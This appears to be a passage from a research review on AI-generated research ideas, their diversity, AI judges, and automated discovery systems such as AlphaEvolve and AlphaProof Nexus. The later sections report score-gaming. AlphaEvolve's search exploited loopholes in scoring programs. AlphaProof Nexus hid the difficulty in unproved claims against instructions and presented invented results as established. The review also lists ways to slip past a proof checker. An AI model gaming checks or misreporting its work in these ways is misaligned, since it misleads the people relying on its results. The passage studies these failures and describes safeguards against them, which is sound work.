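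In their experiment, a model made 20 training passes through about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, its single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model had learned to solve some problems that the original failed in all 256 attempts, but it had lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, coverage on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's.

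This is good evidence that a drop in total coverage can hide real learning, but it comes from models with seven billion parameters and a single training set, so the balance of gains and losses may differ for the largest models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a consensus between the two camps that training mostly improves selection where the model already succeeds and may produce new behavior on problems at the edge of its ability.

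Coverage can also fail to reflect some of the narrowing, because a model may solve every problem but always in the same way. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of problems with many correct solutions and a checker that distinguishes them. Training reduced the variety of one small model's correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons.

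Today's leading models produce very little variety by this measure. In a graph-coloring problem, each point must be assigned a color so that no two linked points match. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 of these problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were valid, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colorings on average. On programming problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 attempts produced between one and four different solutions. The attempts were independent, so a model that is shown its earlier answers and required to give a different one might do better.

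The narrowing can begin with the first step of a solution. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) followed models as they learned Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. In one series, single-attempt accuracy more than tripled, but coverage of possible solutions fell by 43% and the variety of opening moves shrank sharply. A lab might therefore get more variety by assigning agents different starting points than by letting each choose its own.

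### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Ordinary training rewards each attempt separately, which favors the reliable answer. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards the best attempt in a batch instead, so failures cost nothing as long as one attempt succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* and has *k* attempts, a small increase in *p* raises the chance of at least one success by

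*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1)

times that increase. With eight attempts, this factor is 5.6 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. The incentive to improve is about 90 times as strong on the harder problem, whereas ordinary training values both improvements equally.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* reports that this preserved variety and led to more problems being solved. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used a similar reward and found that better exploration later improved single-attempt accuracy too.

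Chen and colleagues use the same principle to decide which problems to train on. Their method gives the most weight to problems the model failed in all eight attempts and ignores those it solved four or more times. On OlympiadBench, basic reinforcement learning cut coverage after 256 attempts from 78.5% to 68.7%. Their method kept it at 78.5% while raising single-attempt accuracy from 28.5% to 37.1%. Stopping the training early also recovered much of the lost coverage.

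d'Aliberti and colleagues save one example of each distinct correct solution when it first appears, then keep training on all of them equally. This stops a common solution from crowding out a rare one, and it increased both accuracy and variety in small models.

A lab can also use the original and trained models together. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) let the trained model make only some of the choices within each answer. With one attempt, this combination was right 19.0% of the time, slightly below the trained model's 19.8%, but it had higher coverage after 256 attempts. Accuracy therefore doesn't have to come with narrowness, at least on these problems.

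### Problems without an answer key

All these remedies depend on a checker that scores the model's attempts during training. If a lab used a judge's opinion as the reward, rewarding the best attempt in each batch would keep the model searching for ideas the judge rates highly, including bad ones.

Researchers can measure coverage only on problems whose answers somebody knows. If a lab's system makes no progress on an open problem, the generator may never have produced a good idea, or the filter may have rejected one. More sampling might help in the first case but not in the second, and the lab can't easily tell which case applies. Without labels from a similar field, it also can't know whether more judges would help, as they did on GPQA, or be useless, as they were on MATH-500.

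Without labels, a lab has little evidence that its judges are right except how often they agree. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on about 9% of them. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.01%.

The lab could test its judges on recently solved problems, but the judges may do better on those than on open ones. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognize a correct fact before they could produce it. A judge could therefore approve a correct solution because it has partly memorized the result, even if it can't assess a new argument. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A judge with this weakness might approve ideas that rest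 on overturned results.

Davidson and colleagues also distinguish checking facts and calculations from judging the quality of something like prose or art, where there is no objective measure to test the judge against. Deciding which research question matters is more like judging prose or art. The experiments also give every correct answer the same score, so they can't measure how much more valuable a bold generator's successes may be.

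## Experiments on generating and judging untested research ideas

New research ideas can't be checked against known answers, so researchers have evaluated AI systems' ideas by asking experts to rate them and, in a few studies, by also carrying them out. A lab that wants to pair a bold generator with a filter needs to know whether the generator's ideas really differ from one another and whether anyone can identify the good ones before testing them.

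### Ratings before and after the work is done

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to each write a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and 79 researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The two sets did not differ significantly in feasibility or overall quality.

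The experts may not have submitted their best ideas. Most thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI system's entries, by contrast, were the top picks from a large pool.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas from that study to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and the AI system had generated 24. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the finished projects blind. The table compares the average scores before and after execution.

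| Score (1–10) | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the experts' ideas on all four measures, but ended up lower on all of them. The AI ideas' scores fell by significantly more, but the final difference between the two groups is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. We can therefore be fairly confident that the AI ideas lost their lead, but much less confident that the experts' ideas were better.

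Before the work was done, reviewers often assumed the proposed method would succeed. Afterwards they saw the results and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had mentioned earlier. In six of the AI projects, the researchers used a cheaper automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human raters, but leaving those six out doesn't change the result.

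The optimizer's curse may also have contributed. The AI ideas had come near the top of a ranking, while each expert submitted a single idea. If the same superficial features raised both an idea's rank and its reviewers' scores, the AI ideas' first scores would be too high even if the system's typical idea was no more overrated than an expert's.

For most of the measures, an idea's score before the work was a weak predictor of its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting at the start tended to be rated less exciting at the end, though with 24 ideas that could be chance. Some of the weak correlation is due to noise, because each idea had only two to four reviewers in the first round. But the reviewers' first opinions were a poor filter even though they were qualified experts reading detailed proposals in their own field.

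### How varied AI ideas are

In 2024, Si and colleagues had the AI system generate 4,000 ideas on each topic. Only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct, even though the researchers listed the titles of earlier ideas in the prompt and instructed the model not to repeat them.

The loss from duplicates depends on how the value of ideas is distributed. If quality follows a bell curve and the distinct ideas are independent, a perfect filter would find an idea about 2.75 standard deviations above average among 200, compared with 3.6 among 4,000. Duplicates would then make up 95% of the samples but reduce the possible gain by only about a quarter. With the fat-tailed distribution described earlier (ξ = 0.5), the best of 4,000 distinct ideas would be worth about four and a half times as much as the best of 200.

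Distinct ideas can also be of the same kind. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, identified a few earlier works that each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences built on. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from the claim that separate lines of work needed connecting, compared with 12% of the ideas in the published papers. People more often replaced a faulty component or separated two mechanisms that others had treated as one. Given the same earlier works, two models from different companies produced ideas that were more like each other than like the human idea.

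Thousands of teams wrote the papers, and their ideas had already passed peer review, so the results don't compare one model with one scientist. They suggest that a lab relying on one model, or even several, gets a narrower range of ideas than a research community does.

The largest study of AI research ideas is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026). They gave 26 language models the background and central puzzle of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked for hypotheses. They then invited the preprints' authors to rate the hypotheses, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

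Models that answer without reasoning produced hypotheses very similar to one another's. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, covered a wider range. Chen and colleagues, however, found that turning reasoning on narrowed the range of ideas in the two models they tested. The share of ideas about connecting separate lines of work rose from 50% to 71% in one model and from 52% to 59% in the other.

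The two studies measured different things. Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the hypotheses were in meaning, so a model could score well by covering many subjects even if it always made the same kind of argument. They also compared different models, which may differ in ways other than whether they reason. Chen and colleagues better isolated the effect of reasoning, but only in two models.

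The scientists rarely proposed null hypotheses, which predict no effect or no difference, and all 26 models proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because journals publish few null results, so the models have seen few. Many failed attempts and abandoned projects are never published. A model that rarely proposes null hypotheses will seldom suggest checking whether an accepted effect is real.

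Systems that run a whole research project may be even more cautious. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), the idea-generating parts of such systems produced the most feasible proposals of any method tested. One of them, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, also produced the least original proposals. The paper cites an earlier finding that agents with more varied ideas do better on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks scored by a program.

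### Prompting for more variety

Labs can get more varied ideas from a model without retraining it. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) ran the most detailed recent test in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. They asked 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions for ten fitness product ideas each, then sorted the ideas by fitness area, customer need and product type. They avoided the usual measures of text similarity because those count one idea worded two ways as two ideas.

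The people covered 208 combinations and GPT-4o covered 89. When GPT-4o played a different ordinary person in each session, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, it also covered 208. Playing well-known fitness entrepreneurs helped less, with 164 combinations, probably because those characters are too similar.

Having the model play an ordinary person made its sessions differ from each other, but each session became more repetitive. Deng and colleagues removed much of this repetition by having the model draft ten short titles, revise them to be more distinct, and only then write out the ideas. With both techniques, 83 model sessions covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for 83 people. The revision step didn't help people.

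Personas are more necessary for newer models. Without a persona, the first ideas from ten sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol covered an average of 4.2 categories, where the minimum is three. The average was 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) also found that personas and a revision step increased the variety of product ideas, but more eccentric personas didn't reliably increase it further. Variety fell sharply when each idea came from a separate session, probably because the model had no access to its earlier ideas and so couldn't avoid repeating them.

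*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that more agents, longer discussions and more varied personas all increased the variety of research ideas. More varied critics made the final proposals more feasible, but GPT-4 was the only judge of quality.

None of this establishes that the extra ideas include better ones. Deng and colleagues leave open how variety relates to usefulness. If a persona makes a model propose odder ideas that are no better, it only adds to the lab's filtering work.

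### Whether people and models can spot the good ideas

In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists' stated willingness to adopt an idea depended most on how likely they thought it was to be true. One extra point for probability went with an increase in willingness about two and a half times as large as the increase for one extra point for novelty. The scientists also favored ideas that resembled their own. They had already published an answer to the question, so they had reason to find a rival answer improbable. Still, a lab that asks the people closest to a problem to filter a bold generator's ideas should expect them to favor the conservative ones, much as some grant panels do.

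Bao and colleagues also had three language models rate the ideas. The models' ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists', partly because the models gave nearly everything a score slightly above the middle of the scale. When the models compared two ideas, they agreed with the scientists 53% to 61% of the time, and rewording the question could change their answers.

In the earlier example with two generators, a correlation of 0.35 is too low for the bold generator to win with 100 ideas but high enough with 1,000. That would be encouraging if 0.35 were the correlation with real quality, but it is only the correlation with scientists' opinions.

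Models can learn these opinions. Bao and colleagues trained a small open model on the scientists' ratings. Given two ideas, the model picked the one a biologist had rated more novel 69% of the time, and the one rated more probable 67% of the time. In a different task, comparing two conference papers, two reviewers agree about which is better 61% of the time. A model trained on the scientists' ratings will presumably also learn their preference for ideas like their own.

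Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on journals' decisions instead. They reduced each published paper to a short pitch containing only the research question and the theory behind it. The judge had to say which of four journal tiers the paper had appeared in, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

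In management research, 11 leading language models averaged 31% accuracy. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members were right 42% of the time by majority vote. A small four-billion-parameter model reached 59% after training on about 4,500 other pitches labeled with their journals' tiers. In the other seven fields, the best trained models scored between 55% and 86%.

The experts' score might improve with larger panels, since only about three experts rated each pitch. But the gap between the small trained model and the much larger untrained ones suggests that the large models lacked examples of what journals choose, and more reasoning didn't make up for it. The trained models were also more confident when they were right, so a lab could act on their confident verdicts and have people judge the rest.

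### Stricter prompts and better judgment

A more modest job for a filter is to reject proposals whose experiments couldn't answer their research question. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,099 proposals extracted from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the results removed. It labels each proposal sound or unsound based on the conference reviewers' soundness scores, and leaves out papers with middling scores or much disagreement among reviewers.

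Twelve language models judged the proposals twice, the second time with a stricter prompt to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each pair of error rates to a batch in which one proposal in 100 is sound.

| Judge and prompt | Accepts sound proposals | Accepts unsound proposals | Precision if 1 in 100 is sound |
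|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 92% | 74% | 1.2% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 36% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97% | 72% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66% | 28% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 75% | 35% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | – |

The strict prompt mainly made most models reject more proposals overall, including many more of the unsound ones but also most of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 benefited more from the strict prompt, so a lab has to test a prompt on the model it will use. Even with the best combination in the table, a lab would accept about 41 unsound proposals for each sound one. These models date from early 2026 or before, and current ones may do better.

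Some of the models' apparent errors may arise because the conference reviewers had read the full papers, and a proposal can look sensible until its results come in. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models were given. The models still accepted 65% of the proposals that the researchers considered unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so some of these labels are probably wrong too.

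### Predicting acceptance is not predicting truth

Each of these tests scores a judge as correct when it agrees with someone's opinion. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they use a journal's tier as a stand-in for quality. But a top journal can publish a surprising, false claim while a minor journal publishes a careful study that finds no effect. A model that predicted tiers perfectly would rank the false claim above the careful study.

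Gong and colleagues point out that citations also take years to accumulate and depend on where a paper appeared and whom its authors know. Citations therefore aren't a good record of whether an idea was worth pursuing when someone had to decide.

Tests built from published papers also leave out most bad ideas. Even Gong and colleagues' lowest tier consists of research that someone considered worth doing and a journal accepted. A bold generator would produce far more hopeless ideas, and perhaps a few unlike anything in the journals. Researchers also often write their introductions after they know the results, so a pitch taken from a finished paper may contain hints about how the study turned out.

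Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with journal tier, and tier has a correlation of 0.5 with an idea's real value. If the scores reflect value only through tier, their correlation with value is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real correlation between tier and value. But that correlation limits how good the filter can be, and more training on journal decisions can't raise it.

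An AI judge's success on one test can be a poor guide to its success on another. Si and colleagues chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rank their system's ideas because, given summaries of one accepted and one rejected conference paper, it identified the accepted one 71% of the time. On the ideas in their study, it agreed with the expert reviewers only 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. The experts agreed with each other 56% of the time, so there was little consensus for any judge to match.

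### Running the experiments instead

When experiments are cheap, a lab can test ideas directly instead of relying on opinions about them. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose ways to improve the training of small models. An automated system then wrote the code and ran the experiments.

One task was to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve math problems. The standard method reached 48.0% accuracy. After each round, the researchers showed the language model its earlier results and asked it to combine the successful ideas and propose some entirely different ones. The best idea reached 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course on the same problem. On a second task, training a small language model quickly, the search cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but human experts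 had cut it to 2.1.

On the second task, the search with feedback clearly beat best-of-N when both generated the same number of ideas. So when the generator can learn from the results, a good checker is better used to give it feedback than to pick from independent samples.

The ideas fell into two groups that closely resemble the output of a conservative and a bold generator. Some only adjusted existing settings, while others changed the algorithm. On the second task, the starting error score was 3.255, and lower was better. GPT-5's adjustments averaged 3.254 and its algorithmic changes averaged 3.894, but its best algorithmic change scored 3.170, compared with 3.195 for its best adjustment. GPT-5 proposed over five times as many algorithmic changes as adjustments, which gave the bolder group more chances to produce the best score. On the math task, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5's best result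 came from adjusting settings.

Si and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to generate ideas, using the experiments' results as the reward. Its average idea improved on both tasks, but its best idea didn't. On the second task, versions of two simple changes rose from 51 to 119 of every 128 ideas over the course of training. Ideas whose code failed to run received no reward, and those the model had thought about longest failed most often, so training favored shorter thinking and easy ideas. The researchers briefly tried penalizing similar ideas and rewarding longer thinking, but stopped when they saw no clear early gain.

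They also chose the winning ideas using the same scores they report, with no held-out test, and didn't check whether the improvements carry over to larger models or other data. Selection alone is unlikely to explain gains this large, but a lab would need to repeat the experiments at full scale before relying on the ideas.

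## Deployed systems whose filter is a program or a proof checker

Si and colleagues fed the results of experiments back to a language model, a design that Google DeepMind had already applied to open mathematical problems and to Google's data centers. In such systems a program or a proof checker filters the candidates, so rejecting bad ones takes little effort. Bold generators are therefore most likely to be worth having in these systems.

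### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

The design goes back to FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023. A language model repeatedly rewrote a short program, and a scoring program selected which versions to keep. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), FunSearch constructed record-breaking cap sets (large sets of points with no three in a line) and found better rules of thumb for packing items into bins. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole files of code.

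*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a problem suited to AlphaEvolve, which is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a closed loop of three or four lines. The user writes a scoring program that runs a candidate program, checks the network it builds for forbidden loops, and counts the lines. The user also supplies a crude starting program and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change.

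*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) then describes the following cycle. The system picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and the user's instructions, and can vary the wording at random to get more varied replies. A language model responds with an edit that specifies a block of code to find and a block to replace it with. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast, to generate many ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to contribute occasional better ones.

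AlphaEvolve applies the edit and tests the new program in stages, so that only programs that do well on quick or easy tests go on to the ones that need more compute. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to score with code, such as simplicity. The new program then enters the database with its scores. High-scoring programs are more likely to become parents, so later edits mostly build on useful changes.

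For many problems, the candidate program searches for good networks instead of building one directly, and it is scored on the best network it finds within a time limit, such as 100 seconds. One slow call to a language model can then start a search through millions of candidate networks, so an ordinary program generates most of the guesses.

### What AlphaEvolve found

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the matched answers are probably optimal.

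AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve also fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Google has used the system to improve job scheduling in its data centers, the design of its chips and the training of the language models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

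Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It again matched the best known answer on most of them and beat it on several, and a problem usually took no more than a few hours to set up. It did best when the score could improve in small steps. On some problems it fell short of answers people had already found. Georgiev and colleagues think experts could have made some of the improvements with ordinary methods.

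A score on particular cases can't establish a general claim. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes asked AlphaEvolve for a program that would work for a problem of any size, and scored it on a range of sizes. For one of these problems, AlphaEvolve found a promising construction. A second system, Deep Think, proved that the construction always works, and AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, turned the proof into a form a computer could check.

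### Programs that exploit the score

AlphaEvolve builds on any program that scores well, even if it does so for the wrong reason. Georgiev and colleagues found the choice of scoring program critical, and they saw the search exploit loopholes instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose because a condition had to hold everywhere but the scoring program checked it only at selected points.

Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the scoring program checks it only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function cos(200πx) passes because it equals 1 at all 101 points, but it is negative over half of the interval.

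A scoring program like this may have a tiny false-positive rate on programs not optimized against it. The rate rises during the search, because once one program exploits the gap, its descendants do too. Testing more candidates makes this more likely, and raising the pass mark doesn't help when the false solution gets a perfect score. A held-out test, such as checking the function at 0.005, would expose the false solution immediately, and requiring a proof that the function stays positive between the points would be better still.

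*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes similar trouble in sets of open problems whose answers a program can check. In one set, a formula passes if it matches a known value to many digits, so the designers need a language model to reject formulas that have the value written in. The designers of another set removed two problems in July 2026 because the checking programs weren't reliable enough at recognizing correct solutions.

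Scoring programs are also no use for most of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to score.

### How AlphaProof Nexus searches for proofs

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, and its compiler checks the proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) introduced AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write Lean proofs.

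The user supplies a theorem in Lean with the word "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean accepts this placeholder in unfinished work. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasons about the problem, edits the file and sends it to the compiler. If a step is faulty, the compiler returns an error message, which the model uses to make its next edit. The model can also break the theorem into smaller claims and leave some of them as "sorry" for later. If a round ends with gaps, the model adds notes on its findings, and the next round starts from there. The search succeeds only when no gaps remain and a final check confirms that the theorem itself hasn't changed.

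The basic agent runs many of these loops independently. The full version can also send a gap in a proof to AlphaProof, which may prove the missing claim, refute it or fail. It also keeps a shared database of unfinished proofs, much like AlphaEvolve's database of programs.

A database of this kind needs scores, but the compiler only passes or fails a proof, so all unfinished proofs get the same result. AlphaProof Nexus therefore uses a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to judge unfinished proofs by comparing them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system converts these comparisons into Elo ratings, as in chess, and the ratings influence which attempts the provers see next. A bad judge can waste a lot of computation, but it can't get a false proof accepted, because the compiler makes the final decision.

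Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version on 353 open problems from a catalog of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, or 2.5%, at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures, or 8.9%, from an encyclopedia of number sequences.

Bloom, who runs the website that hosts the catalog, and Adamczewski count seven separate problems among the nine Erdős results and say four of those problems are unambiguously resolved. Two others remain open because the system proved only some of their parts or a variant.

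Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that the reported cost leaves out the considerable expense of finding out which problems were tractable. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the total would come to about $12,000 per success, given that nine succeeded. The failures may well have cost more than $300 each, since the search on a problem could run for up to 3,000 rounds.

Tsoukalas and colleagues read the highest-rated unfinished proofs for a random sample of the failures to see what had gone wrong. Often the model had moved the entire difficulty into one unproved claim that restated the theorem in slightly different words. It did this even when instructed not to. In other cases it presented the unproved claim as an established result, but the researchers found that it had made the result up.

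The judges had rated these attempts above the alternatives. That ranking may still have been sensible, since every attempt on an unsolved problem has gaps. But a lab with only these judges would have had trouble telling a nearly complete proof from one that was barely started.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a given formal statement. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that this doesn't show that the formal statement captures the intended problem or that the result is new.

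Two of the Erdős problems show how easy it is to get a statement wrong. Both concern the density of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to the set. For numbers that begin with the digit 1, the share is 11% if we count up to 999 and 56% if we count up to 1,999, and it keeps swinging between roughly those levels as we count higher. The set therefore has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9, but no natural density, which exists only if the share approaches a single value.

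The formal versions of the two problems used natural density, and AlphaProof Nexus found proofs for them. Mathematicians then clarified that one problem should use lower density and the other upper density, and the system solved the new versions too. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the second problem is false for natural density, true for upper density and still open for lower density. The compiler would accept a correct proof of any version.

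The same thing happened with a problem on a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green. The system solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The researchers then numerically found a likely counterexample to the intended version, and the system proved that it was one.

The proofs were valid, so a stricter proof checker wouldn't have caught these mistakes, and someone has to read the statement being proved. For the number sequences, a language model wrote the formal statements, so Tsoukalas and colleagues required the system to prove first that each formal definition gave the right opening terms. They then reviewed the successes by hand. This review was still necessary because a definition can give the right opening terms and wrong later ones.

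Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, and a person has to do it only once per problem, even if thousands of attempts follow. This makes proof checking an attractive filter for a bold generator, even though proof checking still depends on human judgment.

The generator could also get a submission past the checker without proving the intended theorem, by redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivially true, adding the conclusion as an assumption, or switching off part of the checking. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with a tool called Comparator, which compiles the submission in isolation, requires its statement and definitions to be identical to a trusted copy, and repeats the whole check from scratch.

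### OpenAI's proofs in 2026

The success rates from May 2026 soon went out of date. That month OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a famous Erdős conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In August the company published ten more results on long-standing problems, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026).

On September 1, OpenAI set a newer internal model to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, and on a few other problems. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, said they hadn't expected the model to solve any of the problems.

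After 88 hours, the agents had a proof that a smooth fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", in the words of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check the proof in Lean. OpenAI published both versions with *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

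In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, computing equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that this much computing would cost between $100 and $1,000. They report that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and has settled special cases of another 27%.

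Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The model found the proof on October 18, and a Lean version followed the next day.

| Test | Problems tried | Solved | Computing cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus on Erdős problems, May 2026 | 353 | 9 (2.5%) | A few hundred dollars |
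| AlphaProof Nexus on sequence conjectures, May 2026 | 492 | 44 (8.9%) | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, 2026 | 68 | 2 (3%) | Up to $300 |
| OpenAI's internal model, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 (9%), some only in part | Perhaps $100–1,000 per result |

These rates don't form a trend because the lists of problems differ so much. For FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and difficult. Four other models solved none of them. By contrast, Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. OpenAI's list included problems far more important than the typical Erdős problem, so solving a similar percentage of them represents much more progress.

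### What became of the failures

Companies seldom disclose what else they tried, so the solutions they announce don't show how often their systems succeed. Adamczewski and Bloom call such solutions "a numerator without a denominator". For the ten results in August, the only figure in circulation is a rumor, which theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated on the social network Mathstodon, that OpenAI tried about 500 problems. That would make the success rate about 2%.

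OpenAI has since disclosed more. The October release implies that about 3,600 problems produced nothing the company chose to publish. For the September effort, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's figures of 130 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce) for Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion for all the problems. So more than half of the output went to problems other than the one OpenAI solved. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

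These figures count failed problems, but to judge how bold the generator was, we'd need to know how many ideas the model tried and discarded on the problems it solved. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results, and outsiders can't rerun the others because the model is private. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that a committee of mathematicians had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that nobody else can use.

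The October results also didn't all go through the same filter. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them, or about 156. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for new mathematics. The 17 affected proofs are a small share of the 372 results, but they include only those whose mistakes had been found by then.

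For the other 58%, readers have to rely on judges, as they do with systems that write proofs in ordinary language, such as Google DeepMind's Aletheia. Some proofs also depend on others. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof uses two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed at the time. If each of those independently had a 95% chance of being right, the conclusion would have about a 90% chance of having a sound proof, even if the 62 pages themselves were flawless.

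Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems either, though some are easy to check. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how primes are distributed, is never zero in a region where mathematicians had long been unable to rule out zeros. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the function's definition from Lean's standard library. Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for a mistake in the statement.

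### Boldness, feedback and stronger models

The evidence is clearest that stronger generators improve results. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic agent on the nine Erdős problems that the full version had solved. It solved all nine with Gemini 3.1 Pro but none with either of two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even though the compiler and its error messages were the same.

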